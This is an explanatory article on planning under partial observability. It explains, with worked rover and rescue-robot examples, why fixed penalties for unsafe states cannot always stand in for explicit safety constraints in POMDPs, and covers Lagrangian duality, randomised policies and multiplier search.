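# Why penalties for unsafe states and rewards for goals cannot always replace safety constraints in POMDPs

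## POMDPs, rewards and the kinds of safety requirement

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the true state of the world. Planners for robots, driverless cars and dialogue systems use POMDPs because sensors can be wrong and actions can fail, so plans have to rely on probabilities. Many of these tasks have a safety requirement, which a designer can express either as an explicit constraint that every acceptable plan must meet, or through the objective, with a negative reward for unsafe states and a positive reward for reaching the goal. In some problems both methods lead to the same plan, but in others no choice of the two rewards leads to an acceptable one, and the robot is either reckless or far too cautious. Telling these problems apart requires exact definitions of the model, the reward scheme and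 "safe", a word that different papers use for quite different requirements.

### A rover with a noisy sensor

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example that can illustrate all the definitions. A rover must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A gives a higher reward but may be rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, which incurs a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. At the start, tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, and the rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time.

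In a slightly simplified version, each *state* specifies whether tunnel A is rocky and where the rover is. The *actions* are to look at tunnel A, enter A or enter B. The *transition probability* T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. Looking leaves the state unchanged. The *observation probability* Z(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The sensor shows "rocky" with probability 0.8 if tunnel A has rocks and 0.2 if it does not.

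Since the rover cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief*: a probability distribution b over states, given everything it has done and observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = α · Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

From right to left, the formula applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, then weights each possible state by how likely the observation is in that state. The constant α rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

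Suppose the rover looks at tunnel A and the sensor shows "rocky". The old belief was 0.5 for rocks and 0.5 for none. Weighting gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for rocks and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for none. These add up to 0.5, so α is 2 and the new belief in rocks is 0.8. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second "rocky" reading raises it to about 0.94, while a "clear" reading takes it back to 0.5.

The old belief, the action and the observation fully determine the new belief. But the rover cannot predict which observation will come, so its possible futures form a tree that splits at every observation. Each path through the tree is a branch, and much of the later disagreement about safety concerns whether a requirement applies to the tree as a whole or to every branch.

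### Policies, returns and the penalty encoding

A *policy* specifies which action to take at each belief, or after each history of actions and observations. An example is "look once; enter A if the sensor shows clear, otherwise enter B". A randomised policy may choose the action, or the whole plan, at random.

To compare policies, the standard theory attaches a reward r(s, a) to each state and action and computes the expected discounted sum of rewards, also called the expected return:

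V(b₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here b₀ is the initial belief, and the expectation is over the true state, the outcomes of actions and the readings. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 60 today. Solving an unconstrained POMDP means finding a policy that maximizes this expectation, with no other requirement.

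The *penalty encoding* squeezes a safety requirement into that format. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, state it in its plainest form: a reward of −P for an unsafe state and +R for a goal state, with P and R both positive. The designer fixes the two numbers before planning starts, and they depend on the state alone. If reaching the goal or an unsafe state ends the run, and γ is 1, a policy's expected return comes to

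R · Pr(goal) − P · Pr(unsafe)

Doubling both P and R doubles every policy's return without changing their ranking, so only the ratio P/R matters. One extra percentage point of risk is worth taking if it raises the chance of success by more than P/R percentage points. If the robot can enter and leave unsafe states repeatedly, the penalty P applies at every visit. If γ is below 1, a collision late in the run reduces the return less than an early one.

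Designers have good reasons to like this scheme. Finding an exactly optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, but decades of work have produced good approximate solvers, and all of them take a reward function as input, so the scheme needs no new software. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) notes that researchers often merge several objectives into a single reward, and that POMDPs with hard cost budgets are often harder to solve than the merged version. The synthesis algorithm of Wang and colleagues handles a safety requirement explicitly by checking every branch, and its running time grew exponentially as they added obstacles to a simulated kitchen.

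A solver with a penalty also always returns the policy with the highest return, however bad that policy is. A constrained problem, by contrast, may have no solution. If rocks might block tunnel B too, no policy can guarantee getting through the cave without touching one. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues returns no policy when it finds no valid one within its limit on the number of steps. Always getting a policy is convenient in a running system, but it gives the designer no sign that the requirement was impossible to meet.

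The drawback of merging reward and cost, according to the same 2022 paper, is that somebody has to set the weights between them. In a 2023 research poster, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) noted that extra penalties on "bad" end states have to be handcrafted. It also noted that constrained POMDPs describe requirements rigorously, but their algorithms scale poorly and they sometimes produce pathological behaviour.

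### Four requirements that go by the name of safety

Whether a penalty can replace a safety constraint depends on the kind of constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations for problems without partial observability. Four kinds of safety requirement are enough for the arguments about penalties in POMDPs.

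An *expected-cost constraint* assigns each state and action a cost of zero or more and requires that a policy's expected discounted sum of costs, starting from the initial belief, not exceed a budget. For the rover, Ho and colleagues set the budget at 5. This constraint has the same mathematical form as the expected return, which makes it the safety requirement closest to a penalty. If costs and rewards share a discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost equals the same weighted sum of their separate values, as Wachi and colleagues point out. One can therefore multiply the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward.

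A grid-navigation POMDP in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows how much such a budget can change the plan. With the cost limited to about 0.692, an approximately optimal policy earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. Without the limit, the reward rose to 3.898 and the cost to 1.302, nearly twice the limit.

A *chance constraint* limits risk, which is the probability, judged before acting, that the policy ever enters an unsafe state. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues model safe planning this way in *ConstrainedZero*. Risk depends only on how likely something is to go wrong during a run, whereas expected cost also depends on how much goes wrong. If a robot has a 5% chance of getting stuck in a hazardous area for 20 steps, its risk is 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1. Its policy would therefore satisfy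 a chance constraint of 0.1 but violate a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of unsafe steps.

The probability of at least one unsafe visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits, so a limit on expected visits also limits risk. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function based on this fact to enforce a chance constraint. Without discounting, the guarantee is exact. With a discount factor below 1, later visits count for less, so the policy may exceed the permitted risk by an amount that shrinks as the factor approaches 1. Even without discounting, the two constraints are not equivalent, because the cost constraint also rules out some policies that meet the chance constraint. They coincide only when a run can contain at most one unsafe visit, that visit has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting.

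Both of these requirements average over the whole tree of observations. An *every-branch requirement* instead requires the belief to stay within limits after every possible sequence of observations, including the unlikely ones. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019) cap the total probability that the belief assigns to unsafe states at λ at all times. Wang and colleagues also require the system to reach a goal. Under their *safe-reachability objective*, every branch must pass only through safe beliefs until it reaches a goal belief, which assigns a high enough probability to goal states.

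A cap on every branch is stricter than a chance constraint when an unsafe state is permanent, as with a robot that breaks and stays broken. The belief at any moment then includes all the damage that may have happened earlier, so averaging over the branches gives a total risk below the cap. If the robot can enter an unsafe state and leave it again, the total risk can exceed the cap because the small probabilities accumulate. For example, ten independent steps with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one unsafe visit, even though no belief exceeded 10%.

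The *almost-sure requirement* is the strictest kind, because it has to hold with probability one. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, look for a policy that enters a bad state with probability zero and reaches a goal state with probability one. Whether a policy meets this requirement depends only on which states are possible under the belief, not on how probable they are. For the rover, a one-in-a-million chance of rocks rules out a tunnel just as a 0.8 chance does. A sensor that is right 80% of the time can never rule rocks out, so the rover cannot enter tunnel A however many "clear" readings it gets. Because only possibility matters, Junges and colleagues need to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

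The rover example shows how much the verdicts can differ. Assume that the rover gets no further readings once inside a tunnel, that rocks damage it without stopping it, and that γ is 1. The budget for expected cost is 5, as in the original example. The other limits, chosen for illustration, are 0.15 for risk and 0.15 for the probability, on any branch, that the rover is driving over rocks.

| Policy | Expected cost (limit 5) | Risk (limit 0.15) | Worst branch (limit 0.15) | Almost-sure avoidance of rocks |
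| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look once, enter A whatever the reading | 5: met | 0.50: broken | 0.80: broken | broken |
| Look once, enter A only after "clear" | 1: met | 0.10: met | 0.20: broken | broken |
| Look twice, enter A only after two "clear" readings | 0.2: met | 0.02: met | 0.06: met | broken |
| Enter B | 0: met | 0: met | 0: met | met |

The policy that looks once and enters A only after a "clear" reading has a risk of 0.10, because rocks are present in half of all cases and the sensor misses them one time in five. But the rover enters A in only half of all runs, and in those runs the chance of rocks is 0.20. Both figures are correct, because 0.10 is the risk before the rover sets off and 0.20 is the risk at the mouth of the tunnel, after a "clear" reading.

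The policy that ignores its sensor drives into the tunnel even after a "rocky" reading, when the expected cost ahead is 8 and the budget is 5. It still satisfies the budget because the equally likely "clear" reading leads to an expected cost of only 2, and the two average 5. Ho and colleagues regard this as a defect of the expected-cost constraint itself. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold at every moment of a run, and shows that methods built for expected-cost or chance constraints can yield policies that violate such a constraint by an arbitrary amount. So a proof that some penalty reproduces one kind of safety requirement is little evidence that a penalty can reproduce the others.

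### The claim and its quantifiers

Doubts about penalties in POMDPs go back to research on rescue teams. In *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, Undurti and How (2010) studied planning for a team of human and robot first responders in a city. They reported that modelling the constraints as large penalties "does not lead to good solutions" even in a relatively simple problem, and they proposed an algorithm that enforces the constraints directly while the team is operating. Undurti's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Planning under uncertainty and constraints for teams of autonomous agents* (2011), continued this work with unmanned search-and-rescue vehicles and a formal definition of risk.

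Eight years after the rescue paper, Wang and colleagues took up the point for robot manipulation. They wrote that the penalty encoding can produce policies that are too conservative or too risky, depending on the rewards chosen, and gave their own example, in which a robot has to choose which hand to use to pick up a cup. The safety requirements in the two papers differ. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* classes the constraints of Undurti and How among those that bound an expectation, whereas Wang and colleagues require every branch to comply. A method that resolves one counterexample may therefore not resolve the other.

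A penalty can reasonably be said to work if every policy that is optimal under it meets the safety requirement and does as well at the task as the best policy that meets the requirement. Both conditions must hold for every optimal policy because a solver may return any of them. A policy that fails the first condition is reckless, or at least non-compliant, and one that fails the second is overcautious.

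A penalty for rocks can be too small or too large. Suppose that tunnel A gives one unit more reward than tunnel B, that looking does not reduce the reward but the rover may look at most twice, and that the penalty is P. If the rover believes with probability p that tunnel A has rocks, entering A instead of B gains 1 − pP on average. At P = 1 the gain is positive whatever the sensor shows, so the rover always enters A, at a risk of 0.50. At P = 20 the rover avoids A even after two "clear" readings, although entering only in that case would have kept the risk at 0.02, well below the limit of 0.15. These examples rule out only these two values of P, so a value in between might still work.

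Three claims are easily confused. The first is that no P and R work in a particular problem, meaning that some policy meets the requirement but the penalty encoding fails for all positive P and R. One example is enough to prove this. Wang and colleagues make this claim about their cup example, where the reward maximiser picks the wrong hand "no matter what values of P and R are".

"Some P works but cannot be known in advance" means that a suitable penalty exists and the difficulty is finding it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), which deals with systems whose state the agent can see, describes how the size of a sufficient penalty depends on the discounting, the system's dynamics and any reward shaping (extra rewards that guide the search for a policy). There is often no practical way to get a closed formula for it. A designer may therefore have to solve much of the problem before being able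 to state it correctly. This is a serious practical objection, but it does not prove that penalties are unable to express the safety requirement.

The strongest claim in favour of penalties is that one penalty P works for all problems. It is also the easiest to refute, because two problems that need incompatible values of P are enough. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports from its experiments that a penalty coefficient giving satisfactory behaviour in one domain may lead to catastrophic failure in another. This shows that P has to be set separately for each problem, but every problem could still have a value of P that works.

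It can be true that every problem has some P that works but false that one P works for every problem. Only an example like the cup, where every value of P fails, refutes both claims. Undurti and How's sentence about large penalties is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the penalties they tried were badly chosen or that no penalty would have worked, and the reader has to judge which from the structure of their rescue problem.

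## Why one fixed penalty can miss every acceptable policy

Later papers describe the result of Undurti and How in two ways. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, cite it as evidence that penalties make a model overly sensitive to the exact value chosen, so that its policies take far too much risk or far too little. A good penalty may then exist but be hard to find. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, make the stronger claim that Undurti and How showed that for some problems no penalty gives the best policy within the risk limit. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020), a dissertation about a drone on a cable, reports that the right penalty may be unclear or may not exist. It adds that a planner which combines reward and risk into a single number can switch abruptly from too conservative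 to too risky. This switch explains why the same result can be read as showing either that a suitable penalty is hard to find or that none exists.

Undurti and How responded by keeping the reward and the constraint separate. In the dissertation's outline of their online algorithm, each constraint violation counts as one unit of cost. Before the mission, the planner estimates the constraint cost beyond the few steps it will be able to look ahead. During the mission, it maximizes reward over those few steps and uses the stored estimate for everything later.

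Suppose the limit on expected violations is 0.1. If a candidate plan has an expected cost of 0.04 within the planning horizon and an estimated 0.08 beyond it, the total is 0.12, and the planner discards the plan regardless of its reward. A plan with costs of 0.03 and 0.05 totals 0.08, so the planner keeps it. The planner then selects the remaining plan with the highest reward, which it can do without a setting for how many points of reward a violation is worth. Undurti and How reported that this method produced policies comparable to those of an offline algorithm for constrained POMDPs. The method depends on the stored estimate of cost beyond the horizon, and Ayton and Williams object that the extra planning needed to guarantee a permissible way to continue may require searching a large state space.

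### Three plans for a damaged building

This invented example with three plans shows how every penalty can fail. A rescue robot at a damaged building can wait outside, search the ground floor or search every floor. A plan's risk is the probability that falling debris destroys the robot, which ends the run. The limit on risk is 0.1. There is no discounting, so a plan's return under a penalty P is its expected reward minus P times its risk.

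| Plan | Risk | Expected reward | Return at P = 30 | P = 40 | P = 50 | P = 55 | P = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search the ground floor | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Search every floor | 0.3 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

With a limit of 0.1, the designer wants the robot to search the ground floor. This plan does at least as well as waiting outside only if 4 − 0.1P ≥ 0, or P ≤ 40. It does at least as well as searching every floor only if 4 − 0.1P ≥ 15 − 0.3P, or P ≥ 55. No penalty satisfies both conditions. Below 50 the robot searches every floor at three times the permitted risk, and above 50 it stays outside and finds nobody. At 50 those two plans tie, one point ahead of the ground-floor search.

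Changing the goal reward R as well as P does not help. Suppose the reward comes entirely from finding a survivor, with R = 25 and success probabilities of 0, 0.16 and 0.6 for the three plans. The ground-floor search is then optimal only if P/R is both at most 1.6 and at least 2.2, so no pair of positive P and R works. This is the strong kind of failure that Wang and colleagues claim for their cup example, although the safety requirement here is a chance constraint.

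A designer cannot find an acceptable policy by tuning P. At penalties of 10 and 49 the robot searches every floor, and at 51 and 100 it waits outside. The designer might conclude that the model is very sensitive to P and try 49.5 and 50.5, but these values would fail too.

Ayton and Williams give an example with the same structure. A planner chooses once among three actions. The permitted probability of failure is 0.004 per unit of expected reward, so an action with an expected reward of 25 may fail at most one time in ten. The third action exceeds its limit. The first and second comply, and the second has the higher expected reward. The planner chooses the third action if the penalty for failure is below 125 and the first if it is above 125. The first and third tie at 125, and no penalty makes the planner choose the second.

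Partial observability does not cause the failure in their example, because the agent can see the state perfectly. It does not cause the failure in the damaged building either. The robot may be unsure which floors are sound, but that uncertainty affects the choice only through each plan's overall risk and reward. These two numbers are harder to compute in a POMDP, but once a planner has them, the penalty combines them in the same way.

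Automating the search for P doesn't fix the problem either. Ayton and Williams describe a 2005 procedure by Geibel and Wysotzki that repeatedly solves the penalized problem, lowering the penalty as long as the resulting policies obey the limit. For the damaged building, this procedure would start with a high penalty, keep producing the plan of waiting outside, and stop near 50, where the next reduction would send the robot to every floor. The final plan would be safe but earn nothing, although a permitted plan earns 4.

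### Which points a penalty can reach

To see why, we can plot each plan as a point, with risk on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Waiting outside is at the origin, the ground-floor search is at (0.1, 4), and the search of every floor is at (0.3, 15). The line from the origin to the last point rises by 50 units of reward per unit of risk. Its height is 5 at a risk of 0.1, so the ground-floor search lies one unit below it.

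For a penalty P, all points on a line of slope P have the same return, because each additional unit of risk along the line adds P units of reward and P units of penalty. Higher parallel lines have higher returns, so the chosen plan is the last point the line touches as it moves up. A steep line last touches the origin, and a shallow one last touches (0.3, 15). No slope makes (0.1, 4) the last point touched, because it lies below the segment joining the other two.

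The upper boundary of such a graph is the line a string would make if stretched tightly over the points from above. A penalty can select the corners of this boundary but not a point below it, even if that point represents a sensible plan.

Whether a plan is a corner depends on how quickly reward grows with risk. In the building, the first 0.1 of risk brings 4 units of reward, or 40 per unit of risk. The next 0.2 brings another 11, or 55 per unit. The rate might rise because going through the door is dangerous in itself, while most of the survivors are upstairs. Because the rate rises, any penalty low enough to make the door worthwhile also makes the stairs worthwhile.

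If the ground-floor search were worth 6 instead of 4, the rates would be 60 and then 45, so every penalty between 45 and 60 would select that plan. At a value of 5.1, the range would shrink to between 49.5 and 51. At 5, the plan would be optimal only for P = 50, in a three-way tie, and below 5 it would never be optimal. Lowering this one reward from 5.1 to 4.9 can therefore turn the over-sensitivity that Khonji and colleagues describe into the impossibility that Ayton and Williams describe.

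With more plans to choose from, the boundary usually has more corners, and the jumps between them may be small enough to ignore. A robot that can search any number of rooms, starting with the most promising and least dangerous, probably has a smooth curve with diminishing returns. The jumps become a problem when decisions are hard to divide, such as entering a building, crossing a bridge or committing to a tunnel.

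The dissertation on the tethered drone argues that people set risk limits subjectively. To avoid both the penalty and the limit, it proposes maximizing the ratio of reward to risk along a path. In the graph, this ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to a plan's point. The ratio is 40 for searching the ground floor and 50 for searching every floor, so the robot would search every floor. Maximizing the ratio removes the need to choose a weight, but it doesn't keep the risk below 0.1. A designer who needs a risk limit would still have to impose it separately.

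### A lottery between two unacceptable plans

The robot can do better than the ground-floor search without exceeding a risk of 0.1 by choosing at random between two other plans before it starts. With probability 1/3 it searches every floor, which would break the limit on its own, and with probability 2/3 it waits outside, which earns nothing. The overall risk is 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1, and the expected reward is 1/3 × 15 = 5, compared with 4 for the best single plan within the limit.

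In the graph, the lottery is the point (0.1, 5) on the line between the two plans. Randomising with different probabilities gives every other point on that line. No lottery among these plans lies above the upper boundary, so 5 is the best expected reward available at a risk of 0.1.

How much the lottery adds depends on the risk limit. If the designer allowed a risk of 0.2, the best permitted single plan would be the ground-floor search, with a reward of 4, while a lottery could search every floor with probability 2/3 and earn 10 on average. A limit of 0.09 would rule out the ground-floor search too, so the best single plan would earn 0, while a lottery could earn 4.5 on average.

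*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) gives a partially observable problem in which the best policy has to be random. The agent has one chance to collect a reward by acting, after which the run is effectively over. It knows that acting immediately earns a reward of 1, but at each step it waits, there is a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears. Its observation is always the same, so it never finds out whether this has happened. After t steps it believes with probability 0.9ᵗ that the opportunity is still there. Acting has a cost of 1 whether or not the opportunity remains. The discount factor is 0.9 for both reward and cost, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 0.95.

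A deterministic policy cannot act immediately, because the cost of 1 would exceed the budget. Its best option is to wait one step, solely so that discounting lowers the cost to 0.9. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the reward is also discounted and the opportunity may be lost during the wait. A randomised policy can act immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise never act, which gives it an expected cost of 0.95 and an expected reward of 0.95.

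A fixed penalty also fails in Kim and colleagues' example, for the same reason as in the damaged building example. If each unit of cost reduces the return by λ, acting at once returns 1 − λ, waiting one step returns 0.81 − 0.9λ, and never acting returns 0. Acting at once is best when λ is below 1, and never acting is best when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes it optimal to wait one step or longer, although waiting one step is the best deterministic policy within the budget.

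Such lotteries need very little randomness. Kim and colleagues cite a result from Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, which are the equivalent models with a visible state. Under an optimal stationary policy, the number of randomisations is at most the number of constraints. A state in which the policy may choose between two actions counts as one randomisation, a state with three possible actions counts as two, and so on. With a single safety budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state and can act deterministically everywhere else.

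A POMDP's observations can sometimes replace the coin, if they happen to have suitable probabilities. For example, the robot could search every floor if an irrelevant sensor reading came out one way, and wait outside otherwise. Kim and colleagues also discuss a theorem that deterministic policies suffice in certain models with continuous states, provided that no single starting state and no single next state has positive probability. But a POMDP with a known initial belief and finitely many observations doesn't meet that condition, because the belief can move to only finitely many values at each step. Their own example has only one observation, so the robot can't use observations to randomize its choice.

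Many engineers dislike randomised policies. Khonji and colleagues remark that users rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems. Ayton and Williams mention that randomised policies are hard to carry out reliably, especially with several agents, and that deterministic ones are easier to interpret and repeat. A randomised policy may also meet the risk limit without serving its purpose. Under the lottery for the damaged building, the robot is destroyed on one mission in ten on average, as the limit permits. But whenever the draw sends the robot upstairs, it faces a risk of 0.3 on that mission, and the operator may not be reassured that the average is within the limit.

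A team can sometimes get the benefit of a lottery without any randomness. Suppose three robots are at three such buildings, and the team as a whole may lose 0.3 robots on average. If each robot gets an equal share of 0.1, all three search the ground floor and the team earns 12. If they pool their shares, one robot searches every floor while two wait outside, and the team earns 15 at the same expected loss. In his thesis, Undurti found that restricting how much risk each agent may take also made it harder for agents to adapt to a changing environment. He introduced an approach in which agents use consensus to let individual agents take more risk, and reported that it earned high rewards.

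A common penalty P can't produce this division of labour because the three robots have the same choices. When P is below 50, they all search every floor, with an expected loss of 0.9 robots, and when it is above 50, they all wait outside. The robots can divide the work only if someone tells them how much risk the team has left.

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes planning harder. Ayton and Williams note that, for constrained problems with a visible state, an algorithm can find an optimal randomised policy in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, whereas finding a deterministic one is NP-complete, which means that researchers know no efficient general method. Khonji and colleagues prove a related result for plans with a small, fixed number of steps. A standard search solves such problems in polynomial time when there is no constraint, even if the state is hidden, but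 a limit on risk makes them NP-hard even for two-step plans with a visible state.

Their proof uses the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable combination of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The risk limit corresponds to the bag's capacity, and each risky action that the plan might take after some outcome corresponds to an item with a weight and a value. A penalty amounts to packing every item whose value per kilogram exceeds some threshold. This may leave out a less efficient item that would still fit, and lowering the threshold may let in an item that is too heavy. Khonji and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that works directly with the risk limit and finds a deterministic plan whose reward is as close to the optimum as the user wants. Its running time grows polynomially with the precision requested.

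### The price of risk

The standard mathematical way to connect a constraint with a penalty is the Lagrangian. For a policy π with expected reward V_R(π), expected cost V_C(π) and a budget ĉ, it is

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ · (V_C(π) − ĉ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or more. The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from a policy's return for each unit of cost above the budget ĉ and adds λ for each unit below it. For the damaged building, the cost V_C is the risk and ĉ is 0.1. Once λ is fixed, the term λĉ is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest return under a penalty of λ. Using a fixed penalty therefore means maximizing the Lagrangian with a λ chosen in advance.

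For any price, the highest value of L is an upper limit on what a permitted policy can earn. A permitted policy costs no more than ĉ, so the bracket is zero or negative, and L is at least as large as the policy's reward. The maximum of L over all policies is at least as large again. Each λ therefore gives a ceiling. For the building, the ceilings at three different prices are:

- λ = 40: searching every floor is best, with 15 − 40 × 0.2 = 7
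- λ = 50: searching every floor gives 15 − 50 × 0.2 = 5, and waiting outside gives 0 + 50 × 0.1 = 5
- λ = 60: waiting outside is best, with 0 + 60 × 0.1 = 6

The *dual* problem is to find the penalty with the lowest ceiling. Here the lowest ceiling is 5, at a penalty of 50. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest ceiling and the best achievable reward. For randomised policies it is zero, because the best lottery also has a reward of 5. For deterministic policies the best permitted reward is 4, so the gap is 1, which is how far the ground-floor search lies below the line in the graph.

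*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows that the absence of a duality gap is not specific to the example. The paper treats each belief as a state and describes a policy by how often it takes each action at each belief, with later occasions discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. If the policy may randomise, the frequencies can vary continuously, and finding the best policy within the budget becomes a linear programme, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. Linear programmes with an optimal solution have no duality gap, so one can solve a constrained POMDP by solving unconstrained ones, with reward minus λ times cost as the new reward, while searching for the best λ.

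A penalty can fail even when its size is right. The right multiplier for the building is 50, but with that penalty, waiting outside, searching every floor and the one-third lottery all have a Lagrangian of 5 and a penalized return of 0. Only the lottery solves the constrained problem. A solver may output any of the three, and because ordinary POMDP solvers look for a deterministic policy, it will probably output one of the other two. By the theorem, the two problems have the same value at the right multiplier, but a policy that is optimal for one may not be optimal for the other.

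Lee and colleagues state that if the right multiplier λ is above zero and the deterministic policy found with it does not use exactly the whole budget, that policy is not optimal for the constrained problem. Their algorithm therefore collects the actions that tie for the highest value of reward minus λ times cost, then picks the probabilities that bring the expected cost to the budget. For the damaged building, it would give probability 1/3 to the action with expected cost 0.3 and 2/3 to the action with expected cost 0, since 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.1. Because the algorithm estimates values by random simulation, exact ties almost never occur, so it has to treat actions with nearly equal values as tied.

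When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on the one-chance problem of Kim and colleagues, it converged to the optimal random choice. They compared it with a simple planner that maximized reward and excluded every action whose estimated cost exceeded the budget. That planner missed the true optimum but converged to the best deterministic policy, which no fixed penalty can do in this problem.

The extra step needs information that the penalty does not contain. For the damaged building, the right multiplier is 50 for a limit of 0.1 and for any other limit between 0 and 0.3. The designer may want the robot to search every floor one time in fifteen (a limit of 0.02) or five times in six (a limit of 0.25), and a planner that receives only the number 50 can't determine which. It also needs the limit, which puts the safety requirement back in the problem as an explicit constraint.

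### Finding the multiplier

Lee and colleagues look for the right multiplier with a simple feedback rule. Starting from any price, the planner finds the best policy at that price, computes its expected cost, and adjusts:

new λ = λ + α · (V_C − ĉ)

Here α is the size of the step. The multiplier goes up when the policy is over budget and down when it is under. Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right multiplier if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. They also give an upper limit for the search. If some policy stays below the budget by a margin τ, the right multiplier is at most the difference between the highest and lowest reward per step, divided by τ(1 − γ). In the one-off choice at the building, the rewards range from 0 to 15 and waiting outside leaves a margin of 0.1, so the same reasoning gives a maximum of 150.

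Suppose the step size α is 10 and the penalty starts at 49.5. The best plan is then to search every floor, which exceeds the risk limit by 0.2, so the penalty rises by 2 to 51.5. Waiting outside is now best. Its risk is 0.1 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 1 to 50.5. Waiting outside is still best, so the penalty falls to 49.5 and the cycle repeats. The procedure selects the full search once and waiting outside twice in every three rounds, the same proportions as in the lottery. If the steps shrink over time, the penalty settles at 50, but the selected plan keeps alternating. Stopping the procedure and keeping its latest plan therefore gives either the full search, which is too risky, or waiting outside, which is useless, but never the ground-floor search.

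Averaging over the rounds, or choosing the probabilities as Lee and colleagues do, recovers the solution, but fixing λ at its final value and running an ordinary solver does not. Yet after a computationally demanding search for λ, a designer would naturally write that value into the reward function as P and go back to using standard software.

A fixed penalty works in some problems. If the best policy without any constraint already meets the limit ĉ, the right multiplier is zero and no penalty is necessary. If the limit does matter, suppose that a policy is optimal at some multiplier λ and its cost is exactly ĉ. Then no permitted policy earns more reward, because every permitted policy's Lagrangian is at least its reward, and none exceeds this policy's Lagrangian, which equals its reward. If this is also the only optimal policy at λ, a solver has to return it, so the fixed penalty is enough.

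If the ground-floor search were worth 6, the building would meet this condition. Every penalty strictly between 45 and 60 would then select only that plan, which would exactly reach the limit of 0.1. If the limit were 0.12, these penalties would still select the best permitted single plan. A randomised policy that searched every floor one time in ten, and only the ground floor otherwise, would earn 6.9 on average, but a designer who has ruled out randomised policies could not choose it.

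Whether a fixed penalty can work therefore depends on which policies the designer accepts. If the designer accepts only deterministic policies, a fixed penalty can work when the best permitted one is a corner of the upper boundary. If randomised policies are also acceptable and the limit affects which policy is best, the limit must also equal that corner's cost. A limit chosen for outside reasons, such as a regulation or the price of a robot, would equal that cost only by chance. A limit of zero is a special case because it lies at the end of the curve, and in the building example any penalty above 50 enforces it.

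Even where a suitable penalty exists, its size depends on the solution. The right size is the slope of the upper boundary at the limit, the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as more risk is permitted. Finding that slope requires knowing what the best policies just below and just above the limit would do and how often they would fail.

A small change in the problem can change the multiplier a lot. Suppose the designer sets P to 50, and then a new survey reduces the value of searching every floor from 15 to 11. The ground-floor search is now a corner of the boundary, and any penalty strictly between 35 and 40 would make it the best policy. With P still at 50, the robot waits outside. The limit of 0.1 would not need to change, because it sets the acceptable risk and the planner works out what that risk is worth.

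Searching for a suitable penalty also takes a lot of computation. Halving the interval from 0 to 150 ten times would narrow the penalty to within about 0.15, but each step requires solving a POMDP and then separately calculating the resulting policy's risk. Ayton and Williams argue that penalty methods in general need this risk calculation, because there is no guarantee that a policy meets the risk limit unless one explicitly computes its probability of failure. A designer who tunes the penalty properly therefore has to compare the risk of one candidate policy after another with the limit, doing by hand the constrained planning that the penalty was meant to avoid.

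Lee and colleagues reduce computation by not solving each POMDP fully. Their planner simulates possible futures from the current belief and updates the multiplier λ while its estimates of reward and cost are still improving. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* extends this combination of tree search and λ updates, which are known as dual ascent, from discrete problems to continuous states, actions and observations. A planner with limited time may therefore act on a value of λ that is still wrong. In a version of the video game Pong that assigned costs to moving away from the centre, Lee and colleagues' planner kept the average discounted cost at 49.95 for a budget of 50, but for a budget of 20 the cost reached 25.36, about a quarter too much. The planner could at least compare its cost estimates with the budget and keep raising λ. With a fixed penalty, nobody would have noticed the same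 overshoot without measuring the cost separately.

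## A requirement on what the robot believes after each observation

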